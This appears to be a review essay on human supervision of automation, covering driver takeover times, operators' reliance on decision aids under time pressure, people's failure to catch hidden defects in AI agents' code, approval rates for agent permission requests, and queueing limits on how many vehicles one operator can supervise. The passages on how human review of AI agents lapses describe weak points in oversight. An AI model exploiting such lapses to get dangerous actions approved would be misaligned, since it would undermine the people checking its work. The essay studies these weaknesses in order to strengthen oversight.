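| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic on the road* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at something hands-free | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the warning* | 0.54 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
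| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | 1.41 s faster |

People take over more slowly when they have more time. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction between how fast drivers can act and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. A fast takeover may therefore reflect danger rather than skill. The ratio of time required to time available is also harder to interpret, because the time people take depends partly on the time they have.

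Drivers usually have their hands on the controls before they are ready to respond. But Zhang found in another experiment that moving the arms from a task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the warning, so a driver who has to put down a phone may be ready to respond before their hands are free.

Studies disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers. An experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, which gave drivers seven seconds to take over and varied the traffic, found the opposite. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Other cars give the driver more to check, but they may also make the situation feel more urgent.

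A sudden increase in workload may also affect takeovers. *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation* (Wagner, 2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which drivers played a question game as they approached an incident. Those in an automated car slowed down less effectively than those driving manually. Merat and her colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggested that the workload in the automated car was manageable until drivers also had to take over, when it suddenly became too high.

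### Takeovers without a deadline

Most experiments test emergencies, but a car may also return control because it is about to leave the motorway. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied 26 people in a simulated car travelling at 70 miles an hour. A recorded voice asked them to resume control, and the researchers had told them to do so only when they felt safe. The median time was 4.46 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.06 when they had been reading a magazine, according to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*. Individual takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

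Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, repeated the test with 12 drivers in a Tesla on British motorways. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator. The drivers on the road had extra training and could take over by braking or steering, whereas those in the simulator had to press a button on a tablet. The simulator may therefore have exaggerated the delay. Takeover times also varied widely on the road, where the slowest was 15.41 seconds, five times the median.

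The drivers were free to wait, so these figures don't show how long the slowest would take in an emergency. They do show the risk of using emergency data to plan routine takeovers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of seven seconds could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when nothing requires it. The range of the car's sensors limits the lead time for an obstacle, but satellite navigation can give much earlier notice of a motorway exit or known roadworks, so a short lead time has no obvious benefit in those cases.

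### Why the average is a poor guide

Suppose the median driver needs 3 seconds to take over, and every driver then needs another 3 seconds to change lanes. With a time budget of 7 seconds, the median driver finishes with 1 second to spare, but anyone who needs more than 4 seconds to take over finishes too late.

The number of drivers who take over late depends on how much takeover times vary. These times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which can be represented by a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Here that bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5. The resulting takeover times average 3.4 seconds, with a spread similar to that in some experiments.

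| Time budget | Time left for taking over | Too late per 1,000 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 3 s | 500 |
| 7 s | 4 s | about 280 |
| 10 s | 7 s | about 45 |
| 13 s | 10 s | about 8 |

A company that tested only whether seven seconds suited the average driver would approve a time budget that is too short more than a quarter of the time. The example assumes that people take equally long however little time they have. Some would actually hurry, as Gold's drivers did, so fewer would be late but more might brake or swerve dangerously. The curve also leaves out rare extremes, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that the outliers determine the risk of a collision, and that the safety of a budget can't be judged from their averages.

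Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments that reported takeover times, takeover took an average of 2.65 seconds and left 6.00 seconds of the recommended budget. Liang and colleagues suggest that the best length for this margin could be two to three times the takeover time. However, in eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. These experiments can show that a shorter budget was worse, but not that the recommended one was long enough.

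More time to take over is not always better, because people may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve and then slowly decline as the available time increases, and they leave this for researchers to test. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure a good takeover. In one experiment, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another group of researchers, who also valued efficiency, considered 10 seconds acceptable.

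### Startle and surprise

A warning can also disrupt the response it is meant to produce. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm, and sharply raises stress. A loud bang can startle even a pilot who knows it is coming. Surprise is the reaction to an event that doesn't fit one's expectations, and it can occur without startle, such as when the autopilot's settings change silently. In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues propose a model of how startle and surprise each affect pilots.

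A surprised person has to replace a mistaken understanding of the situation with one that fits. Landman and colleagues call this reframing in *Keep Calm and Reframe*. Stress can severely impair it. Suppose a drone operator shuts down a motor they believe is failing, but the drone keeps climbing. The operator now has to consider that the fault may be in the sensor or the command link. If a siren has just startled them, they may repeat the same command instead. A quieter siren would startle them less, but it wouldn't show them what was wrong.

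In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from aerodynamic stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced the same problem in 2009. After practising in predictable scenarios, each pilot recovered from one stall they expected and one that came as a surprise. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recommended procedure when surprised.

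The pilots knew the procedure and had just practised it, so ignorance can't explain the difference. A stall would probably surprise them more during an ordinary flight than in a simulator.

### The first failure

People usually handle their first failure worse than later ones, probably in part because it surprises them. A driver facing a first failure also has to work out what the warning means and how to switch off the automation. Afterward, the driver knows the procedure and may start watching for another failure. The one-second improvement that Zhang and colleagues found could reflect any of these changes. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* reports that 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco also became faster with experience, so the improvement isn't limited to simulators.

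Experiments tend to hide this effect. In 92 of Zhang's 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, which generally means they took over more than once. Suppose a driver takes 4 seconds the first time and 3 seconds each of the next nine times. The average is 3.1 seconds, but the relevant figure is 4 for someone who supervises a reliable car and may face only one failure in years. Even Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, whose takeovers were slow, resumed control about a dozen times per drive.

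Takeover times look even better when people expect a failure. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers, whose job was to wait for failures, responded in 0.84 seconds on average across 272 events on public roads. By contrast, Stanton and colleagues found in 1997 that more than a third of drivers failed to regain control when adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, stopped working properly. Average takeover times can omit such cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time.

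### Remote operators

A person supervising self-driving vehicles from a control room first has to decide whether a vehicle needs help, perhaps while other requests are queued. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, had 24 people monitor videos from fleets of three to nine simulated vehicles. When a vehicle seemed stuck, they could assign it to another operator, who would in theory take over. Each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary and a border that changed from green to amber after ten seconds.

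In some of the final events, the researchers withheld the amber alert, expecting people to overlook more vehicles that needed help. Instead, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response bias rather than sensitivity.

Bogg and Birrell argue that people made the extra interventions because they were uncomfortable with an unresolved event and preferred acting to waiting. By their account, the alert reassured people that the system had registered the stop. As evidence, they report that people were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, during stops that averaged 45 seconds.

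But a long stop is also better evidence that something is wrong. Another possible explanation is that the display itself may have made participants suspect a fault. They had learned that green meant the vehicle was moving and amber meant it had probably stopped only temporarily, so when the alert was missing, a stationary vehicle's green border contradicted its timer. Needless interventions also had no consequences for participants, whereas a real operator who intervened too often would delay other vehicles.

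The vehicles' text messages had the strongest influence on whether people intervened. People intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Operators who follow messages this closely may neglect a vehicle that has failed to detect its own problem.

Conflicting information can also prompt people to step in. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, had 33 people supervise a simulated ground vehicle while a drone flew ahead and filmed the route. The footage could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take manual control, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest delay. The two sources also conflicted half the time, and everyone had practised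 with two takeover requests, so neither the conflict nor the request was likely to surprise them much.

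## Do hurried supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Bogg and Birrell's participants mostly followed the vehicles' messages. Many supervisors always work this way, accepting or rejecting what a machine proposes. For example, a drone console might recommend landing in a nearby field because a motor is drawing too much current, and the operator has a few seconds to agree or choose something else. Systems that make such recommendations are called decision aids. Their users can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and haste may affect these errors differently, so a hurried operator could make fewer errors overall and still catch fewer of the aid's mistakes.

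### When haste improves results

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a decision aid (*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*). They varied how reliable the aid was and how much time people had. People with less time followed the aid more often. This improved how well the person and the aid performed together when the aid was highly reliable, and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

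Another experiment that Rice and Keller published in 2009 suggests why haste can help. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to follow its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure apparently kept them from replacing good advice with their own worse judgement. But someone who accepts all of the aid's advice performs exactly as well as the aid and catches none of its mistakes.

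The 2013 study also varied how hard the targets were to find, and hurrying helped less when they were easy. People can judge an easy target well on their own, so they have less to gain from the aid.

People may keep following an automated aid after the time pressure has gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students worked through two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been in a hurry in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they had more time. They had learned that following the aid worked well, and they kept doing so even when they had time to overrule it. This habit is useful while the aid is reliable, but if a software update made the aid worse, the habit would lead the operator to accept its new mistakes.

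Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits towards the end. Under time pressure, people used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

### Searching luggage against the clock

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested whether haste would also help people searching X-ray images of luggage for dangerous items. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some had no aid, some had a highly reliable one and some had an unreliable one. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants also agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations.

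The effect of time pressure depended on when the aid's advice appeared. In one experiment, the advice appeared before participants inspected the image, and having less time worsened results with or without the aid. In another, the advice appeared after participants had inspected the image but before they made their final decision, and having less time worsened results only for people without the aid.

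Someone who has inspected a bag can treat the advice as a second opinion, while someone who sees "no threat" first may search less carefully. This could explain the difference, but the difference comes from comparing two experiments. The result also doesn't show that hurried people caught the aid's mistakes when its advice came after their inspection. They could have made up for a rushed inspection by accepting more of the advice.

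An aid's reliability may matter more than when it gives its advice. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure made people without an aid worse at telling whether an image contained a target, but it did not affect people with a highly reliable aid in this way. People searched less of the image when they had the aid, which implies that they got its advice before they had finished looking. Here too, people with the aid did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had.

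*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports a related experiment in which some participants had five seconds per image and others had ten. The researchers analysed data from 45 people, none of them professional screeners. Participants used the mouse to move a small window over the greyed-out image, so the researchers could record how much of the image each person inspected. Each person did half the task alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time.

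People were 90.4% accurate with ten seconds and 83.7% accurate with five. With less time, their miss rate for guns and knives rose by 9.4 percentage points and their false alarm rate by 4.0. They uncovered the image faster, but stopped after seeing less of it when the bag contained no weapon. In signal detection terms, they became less sensitive and more reluctant to report a threat. The scoring probably contributed to this pattern, because running out of time counted as reporting no threat.

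The aid did not help. People were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, and there was no sign that hurried people depended on it more. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rice's because their time limit was milder and because people working alone were more accurate than the aid, so they had good reason not to follow it closely.

That second reason applies less well to the hurried group. Averaged over both halves, hurried people were right 83.7% of the time, slightly less than the 85% they would have scored by always following the aid. People with ten seconds did clearly better than the aid by using their own judgement.

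### When blind following beats checking

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often it corrects bad advice and how often it spoils good advice. Checking leads to fewer errors than blind following when:

share of bad advice caught × share of advice that is bad > share of good advice rejected × share of advice that is good

An aid that is right 95% of the time gives good advice 19 times as often as bad advice. For most of the operator's rejections to be correct, the operator must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. If the aid is right 80% of the time, the operator need only be more than four times as likely to reject a bad one.

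Suppose an operator with plenty of time catches 80% of the aid's mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of its good advice. In a hurry, the same operator catches 50% and wrongly rejects 6%. The table shows the errors that remain after 1,000 recommendations.

| Reliability of the aid | Following it blindly | Checking with enough time | Checking in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 29 | 82 |
| 80% | 200 | 56 | 148 |

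With the 95% reliable aid, hurried checking leaves 25 of the 50 bad recommendations in place and wrongly changes 57 good ones, for a total of 82 errors. Accepting every recommendation unchecked results in 50 errors, and checking with enough time results in fewer still. With the 80% reliable aid, even hurried checking is better than none. This matches the pattern Rice and colleagues found, if haste leads people to stop checking altogether.

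The comparison treats all errors as equally serious. If an accepted mistake can crash a drone and is weighted ten times as heavily as a needless rejection, accepting every recommendation from the 95% reliable aid gives a weighted error total of 500 per 1,000 recommendations. Hurried checking gives 307, so it becomes the better choice.

An average reliability of 95% can also hide situations in which the aid is much less reliable. Suppose the aid makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, with 10 mistakes on 900 ordinary flights and 40 on 100 unusual ones, such as flights in freezing rain. It is right almost 99% of the time on ordinary flights but only 60% of the time on unusual ones. An operator who follows it blindly will have a good record on ordinary flights but will often accept bad advice on unusual ones.

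The operator in this example would do best to follow the aid on ordinary flights and check it on unusual ones. Even hurried checking would cut the errors on unusual flights from 40 to about 24, and the total from 50 to 34. This requires the operator to recognise which flights are unusual and judge them as accurately as ordinary ones.

People in a hurry may be particularly bad at catching a machine's mistakes. In the 2021 luggage experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with five seconds they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when the weapon was outside that quarter. If the hurried drone operator caught only 20% of the aid's mistakes on unusual flights and wrongly rejected 12% of its good advice, about 39 errors would remain, hardly fewer than if the operator followed the aid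 blindly.

Real aids are also likely to fail on unusual or hard cases, and Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) built this into their experiment in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. For each pair, people judged whether the faces showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 72 of 78 pairs, and the researchers placed its six mistakes on pairs that a real system had rated close to the boundary between a match and a mismatch.

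The system's answers improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. People's final answers were still less accurate on average than the system's, even though the researchers had told them it was right 92.3% of the time. When the system was wrong, its answer made people less accurate at all three time limits, so judging the faces first did not prevent people from giving up a correct answer. The faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so people could not look again if they disagreed with it.

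The experiment included only two system mistakes per time limit, too few to measure precisely how haste affects people's ability to catch them. An earlier version by the same researchers, using different faces, showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant, perhaps because people did unexpectedly well on those faces without help. That explanation would fit the 2013 finding that haste brings less benefit when targets are easy.

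### Explanations under time pressure

Operators might catch more mistakes if the aid were more transparent, meaning that it revealed more about how it reached a recommendation. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Salatino and colleagues add that people with less time detected fewer of the aid's errors.

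Greater transparency made people more accurate, and they trusted the aid more and found it easier to use. But it did not reduce the harm caused by time pressure. People need time to read an explanation and compare it with the situation, and they have less of it when they must decide in 12 seconds. A company that adds explanations to its drone console may get better decisions, but it should not expect operators to decide as well in 12 seconds as in 25.

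Hurried supervisors may miss mistakes because of stress as well as lack of time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people worse at telling which advice to follow and which to reject, and slightly lowered their accuracy. Other participants, who stood to lose money but had no added time pressure, spent 40% longer on their first decision but still used the advice less well overall. This suggests that worry about the outcome can impair judgement even when people take more time.

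### Experts and responsibility

Most of these experiments used people with little experience of the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with suggestions from an AI system. In each session, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

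The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7% of consultations, experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after a wrong suggestion from the AI. The time limit did not make this more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

One common way to measure such reliance is the weight of advice:

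weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight an expert gives to advice is 0 if the expert ignores it and 1 if the expert accepts it completely. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees a suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% gives the suggestion a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that the experts relied significantly more on the AI when time was limited.

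The two-week gap makes this rise hard to interpret. An expert who hastily estimated 70% for a sample that contained 50% tumour cells would probably give a lower figure on a second look, even without help. If the AI suggested 50%, the change would look like reliance on the AI. Haste tends to make first estimates less accurate, so it could raise apparent reliance without making experts more willing to follow advice.

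Salatino and colleagues studied a higher-stakes decision, with 36 Belgian military cadets and officers playing drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some trials, participants received AI advice after reviewing the scenario. The researchers expected participants to rely more on the AI when rushed, but report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often they attacked. This doesn't settle whether participants followed bad advice, because someone who wrongly attacks on the AI's advice in one trial and wrongly holds back in another has the same attack rate as someone who is right both times.

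Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they used the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. They averaged 73.3 when participants had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had four. Participants still felt largely responsible in every condition, and the study doesn't show whether such small differences would change how carefully people check advice.

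Researchers disagree about what Rieger and Manzey's experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds show. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as a case of hurried people relying less on automation, while Salatino and colleagues take them as a sign that hurried people may rely on it too much. Overall accuracy cannot settle the disagreement, because accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice both lower it. Researchers have to report separately what people did when the aid was right and when it was wrong.

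### Checking an AI agent's work

An AI agent can carry out a task with many steps, such as writing, running and correcting a program. Its supervisor judges finished work instead of a single recommendation, and may have to work out what could be wrong before checking for it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, where researchers can plant a defect and see whether people remove it.

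In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

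People resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to resolve a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

Few of the failures were due to a complete lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required checks. One task asked for a program to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. People produced evidence of a hidden defect 35 times, and in five of those cases they didn't recognise what it meant.

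People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking patiently might help people find defects, but finding one also takes more time, since the person then has to correct the code and test it again.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A difference this large would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time.

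The 11 tasks came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. The 9% success rate is also lower than a temporary rise in alertness after a failure would explain. People resolved 39% of hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so their success should have returned to about that level once the effect wore off. The low figure may therefore be partly due to chance, or one correct result may have made people unusually trusting.

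### What a high approval rate can show

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

Most requests may be harmless, so such a rate alone does not show that people are careless. For example, two reviewers might each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

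| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Approval rates can prove that reviewers approved bad requests only if the share of bad requests is known to exceed the share of rejections. If 50 of 1,000 requests were dangerous and a reviewer rejected only 30, the reviewer approved at least 20 dangerous ones. A rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that agents made fewer objectionable requests.

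Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Someone can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't establish that users check plans more carefully.

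Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands.

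This shows much more directly that people approve dangerous commands, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The fall during the session resembles the vigilance decrement. It could also reflect differences between people, if those who saw more requests worked fastest and read least. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

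Approval rates also leave out actions that people are never asked to approve. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. A user who turns off the requests because there are too many no longer affects the approval rate.

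Even someone who reads every request may be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what approving it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading the request more closely would not reveal that code.

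People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

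Developers who knew about the risks did not report reviewing more carefully either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits and did not measure how many harmful actions they approved.

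### Approval over months

Growing carelessness could show up as a trend in approval rates, but not in a single rate. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to shared software projects. In 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. These rates are far below those for permission requests, partly because reviewers often comment on a change without approving or rejecting it.

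The reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The proposed changes did not become smaller, and approval of human programmers' changes fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers had probably become used to approving agents' work and were inspecting it less.

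Better code would produce much the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on and more reason to approve. A sensible reviewer also checks a source less closely once it has proved reliable. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer gained experience as the months passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational if quality improved.

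The typical delay between a proposed change and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had growing backlogs, which would mean they were under more time pressure as well as more used to the agents. The delay doesn't show how long anyone spent reading the code, so it can't separate time pressure from familiarity as explanations.

None of these studies of AI agents varied time pressure. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when hurried, but the programming experiment did not test this. The evidence that haste makes people miss a machine's mistakes therefore comes from experiments with luggage, vehicles and other tasks that had time limits of seconds. Reviewing an agent's code can take minutes or hours, and a hurried reviewer can postpone the review or skip part of it, which participants in those experiments could not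 do.

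## How many systems can one person supervise?

How many robotaxis one person can supervise depends on how long each runs without help and how long the help takes. A robotaxi that stops at a junction may block traffic until someone answers its request, whereas a reviewer can leave an AI agent's code until the next morning.

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Performance may fall suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when a navigation system drifts. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the machine working properly again.

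Suppose each vehicle runs for 20 minutes between requests and the operator takes 30 seconds to answer one. While the first vehicle runs for its 20 minutes, the operator can help 40 others for 30 seconds each, and by then the first needs help again. One person can therefore keep 41 vehicles going. This number is the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Olsen, Goodrich and other robotics researchers developed the measure in the early 2000s for ground robots. It describes an ideal case in which identical vehicles request help in perfect rotation and the operator notices each request immediately. With 41 vehicles, the operator would also be busy every second of the shift.

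### Time spent waiting

In practice, vehicles have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish three reasons. The operator may be working out what to do about the vehicle, may be busy with another one, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Interaction time already includes the first kind of wait, so the revised formula adds only the other two:

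fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, an average wait of 90 seconds would cut the fan-out from 41 to 11.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Drones waited an average of 81.5 seconds for operators' decisions, 35.0 seconds in queues, and 263.7 seconds because of problems that operators failed to notice. Including these waits in the formula reduced estimated capacity in the busier of two scenarios by 36% to 67%, depending on the software the operators had. The reduction was 36% even with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

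Another version of the software predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones, so an aid meant to reduce their workload seems to have narrowed their attention. But only three people used each version, and most of the differences between versions in how many problems operators missed were small enough to be due to chance.

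The figure for unnoticed problems may also be too high. Cummings and Mitchell recorded a lapse when a drone needed help and the operator was neither dealing with it nor working on another task. They tracked this through mouse clicks and computer records, so they could have counted an operator who was silently thinking about the problem as unaware of it.

The revised formula counts all the time a vehicle waits as time the operator spent on it. This makes sense for lapses, when the operator is helping no one. During a queue, the operator is helping another vehicle, so the formula counts the same seconds twice. The queue also grows with the number of vehicles, so a planner needs to know the fleet size before using the formula to calculate it. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

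### A queue with one operator

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how waits depend on the size of the fleet. The simplest model has one operator who answers requests in order of arrival. The requests come at random moments, independently of one another, and the answers vary in length around an average of 30 seconds, with many short ones and a few long ones. The average wait before an answer begins is:

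average wait = average answer time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of working time the operator is busy. If 20 vehicles each send a request every 20 minutes, the operator receives one request a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, utilisation is 50%.

| Vehicles | Utilisation | Average wait | Average wait if stopped vehicles send no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
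| 20 | 50% | 30 s | 23 s |
| 28 | 70% | 70 s | 46 s |
| 36 | 90% | 270 s | 90 s |

Going from 20 vehicles to 28 adds 40 seconds to the wait, and the next eight vehicles add 200 seconds. The waits occur because requests come at random times, sometimes in clusters, and a busy operator has few gaps in which to catch up.

The simple model overestimates the longest waits because in it a stationary vehicle keeps sending requests at the usual rate. The last column corrects for this, which also lowers utilisation slightly. With the same correction, vehicles in a fleet of 41, the full fan-out, would wait an average of 139 seconds, and about five would be standing still at any moment. The operator in this model never tires, overlooks a request or gives a wrong answer, so the delays depend only on how often requests arrive and how long they take to handle.

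### Is there a limit at 70%?

Cummings and Mitchell write that operators perform significantly worse when utilisation exceeds 70%. They cite a 1978 study of air traffic control by David Schmidt, a 1983 book on engineering models by William Rouse, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* that Schmidt used a queueing model and found that the average delay to controllers' tasks rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In the simple queue above, the wait also rises over that range, from 56 to 90 seconds, even though the imaginary operator works equally well throughout. Schmidt's result is a good reason to keep utilisation down, but it doesn't show that people start to make more mistakes at 70%.

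Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 experiment is more direct evidence. People redirected cruise missiles in flight, and those who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Cummings and other colleagues reported a similar effect in 2010 among people supervising several drones. However, the 2007 experiment also varied the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenarios. Busier people may have done worse because they had more to keep track of, rather than because they had less time to rest.

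Lee and his colleagues looked for the effect in a simplified air traffic task. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions, alternating between short breaks and longer periods of work. The researchers calculated utilisation from the start of each break, so it began low and rose to 90% as the work went on. On a straight line fitted to the results, the error rate is about 30% at 50% utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The researchers described the relationship as linear, with no sudden change at 70%.

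In this experiment, high utilisation always meant that a student had been working longer since the last break, so the rise in errors could be due to tiredness. Every student had the same overall utilisation of 90%, so the results can't show whether someone whose job averages 60% would do better than someone whose job averages 80%.

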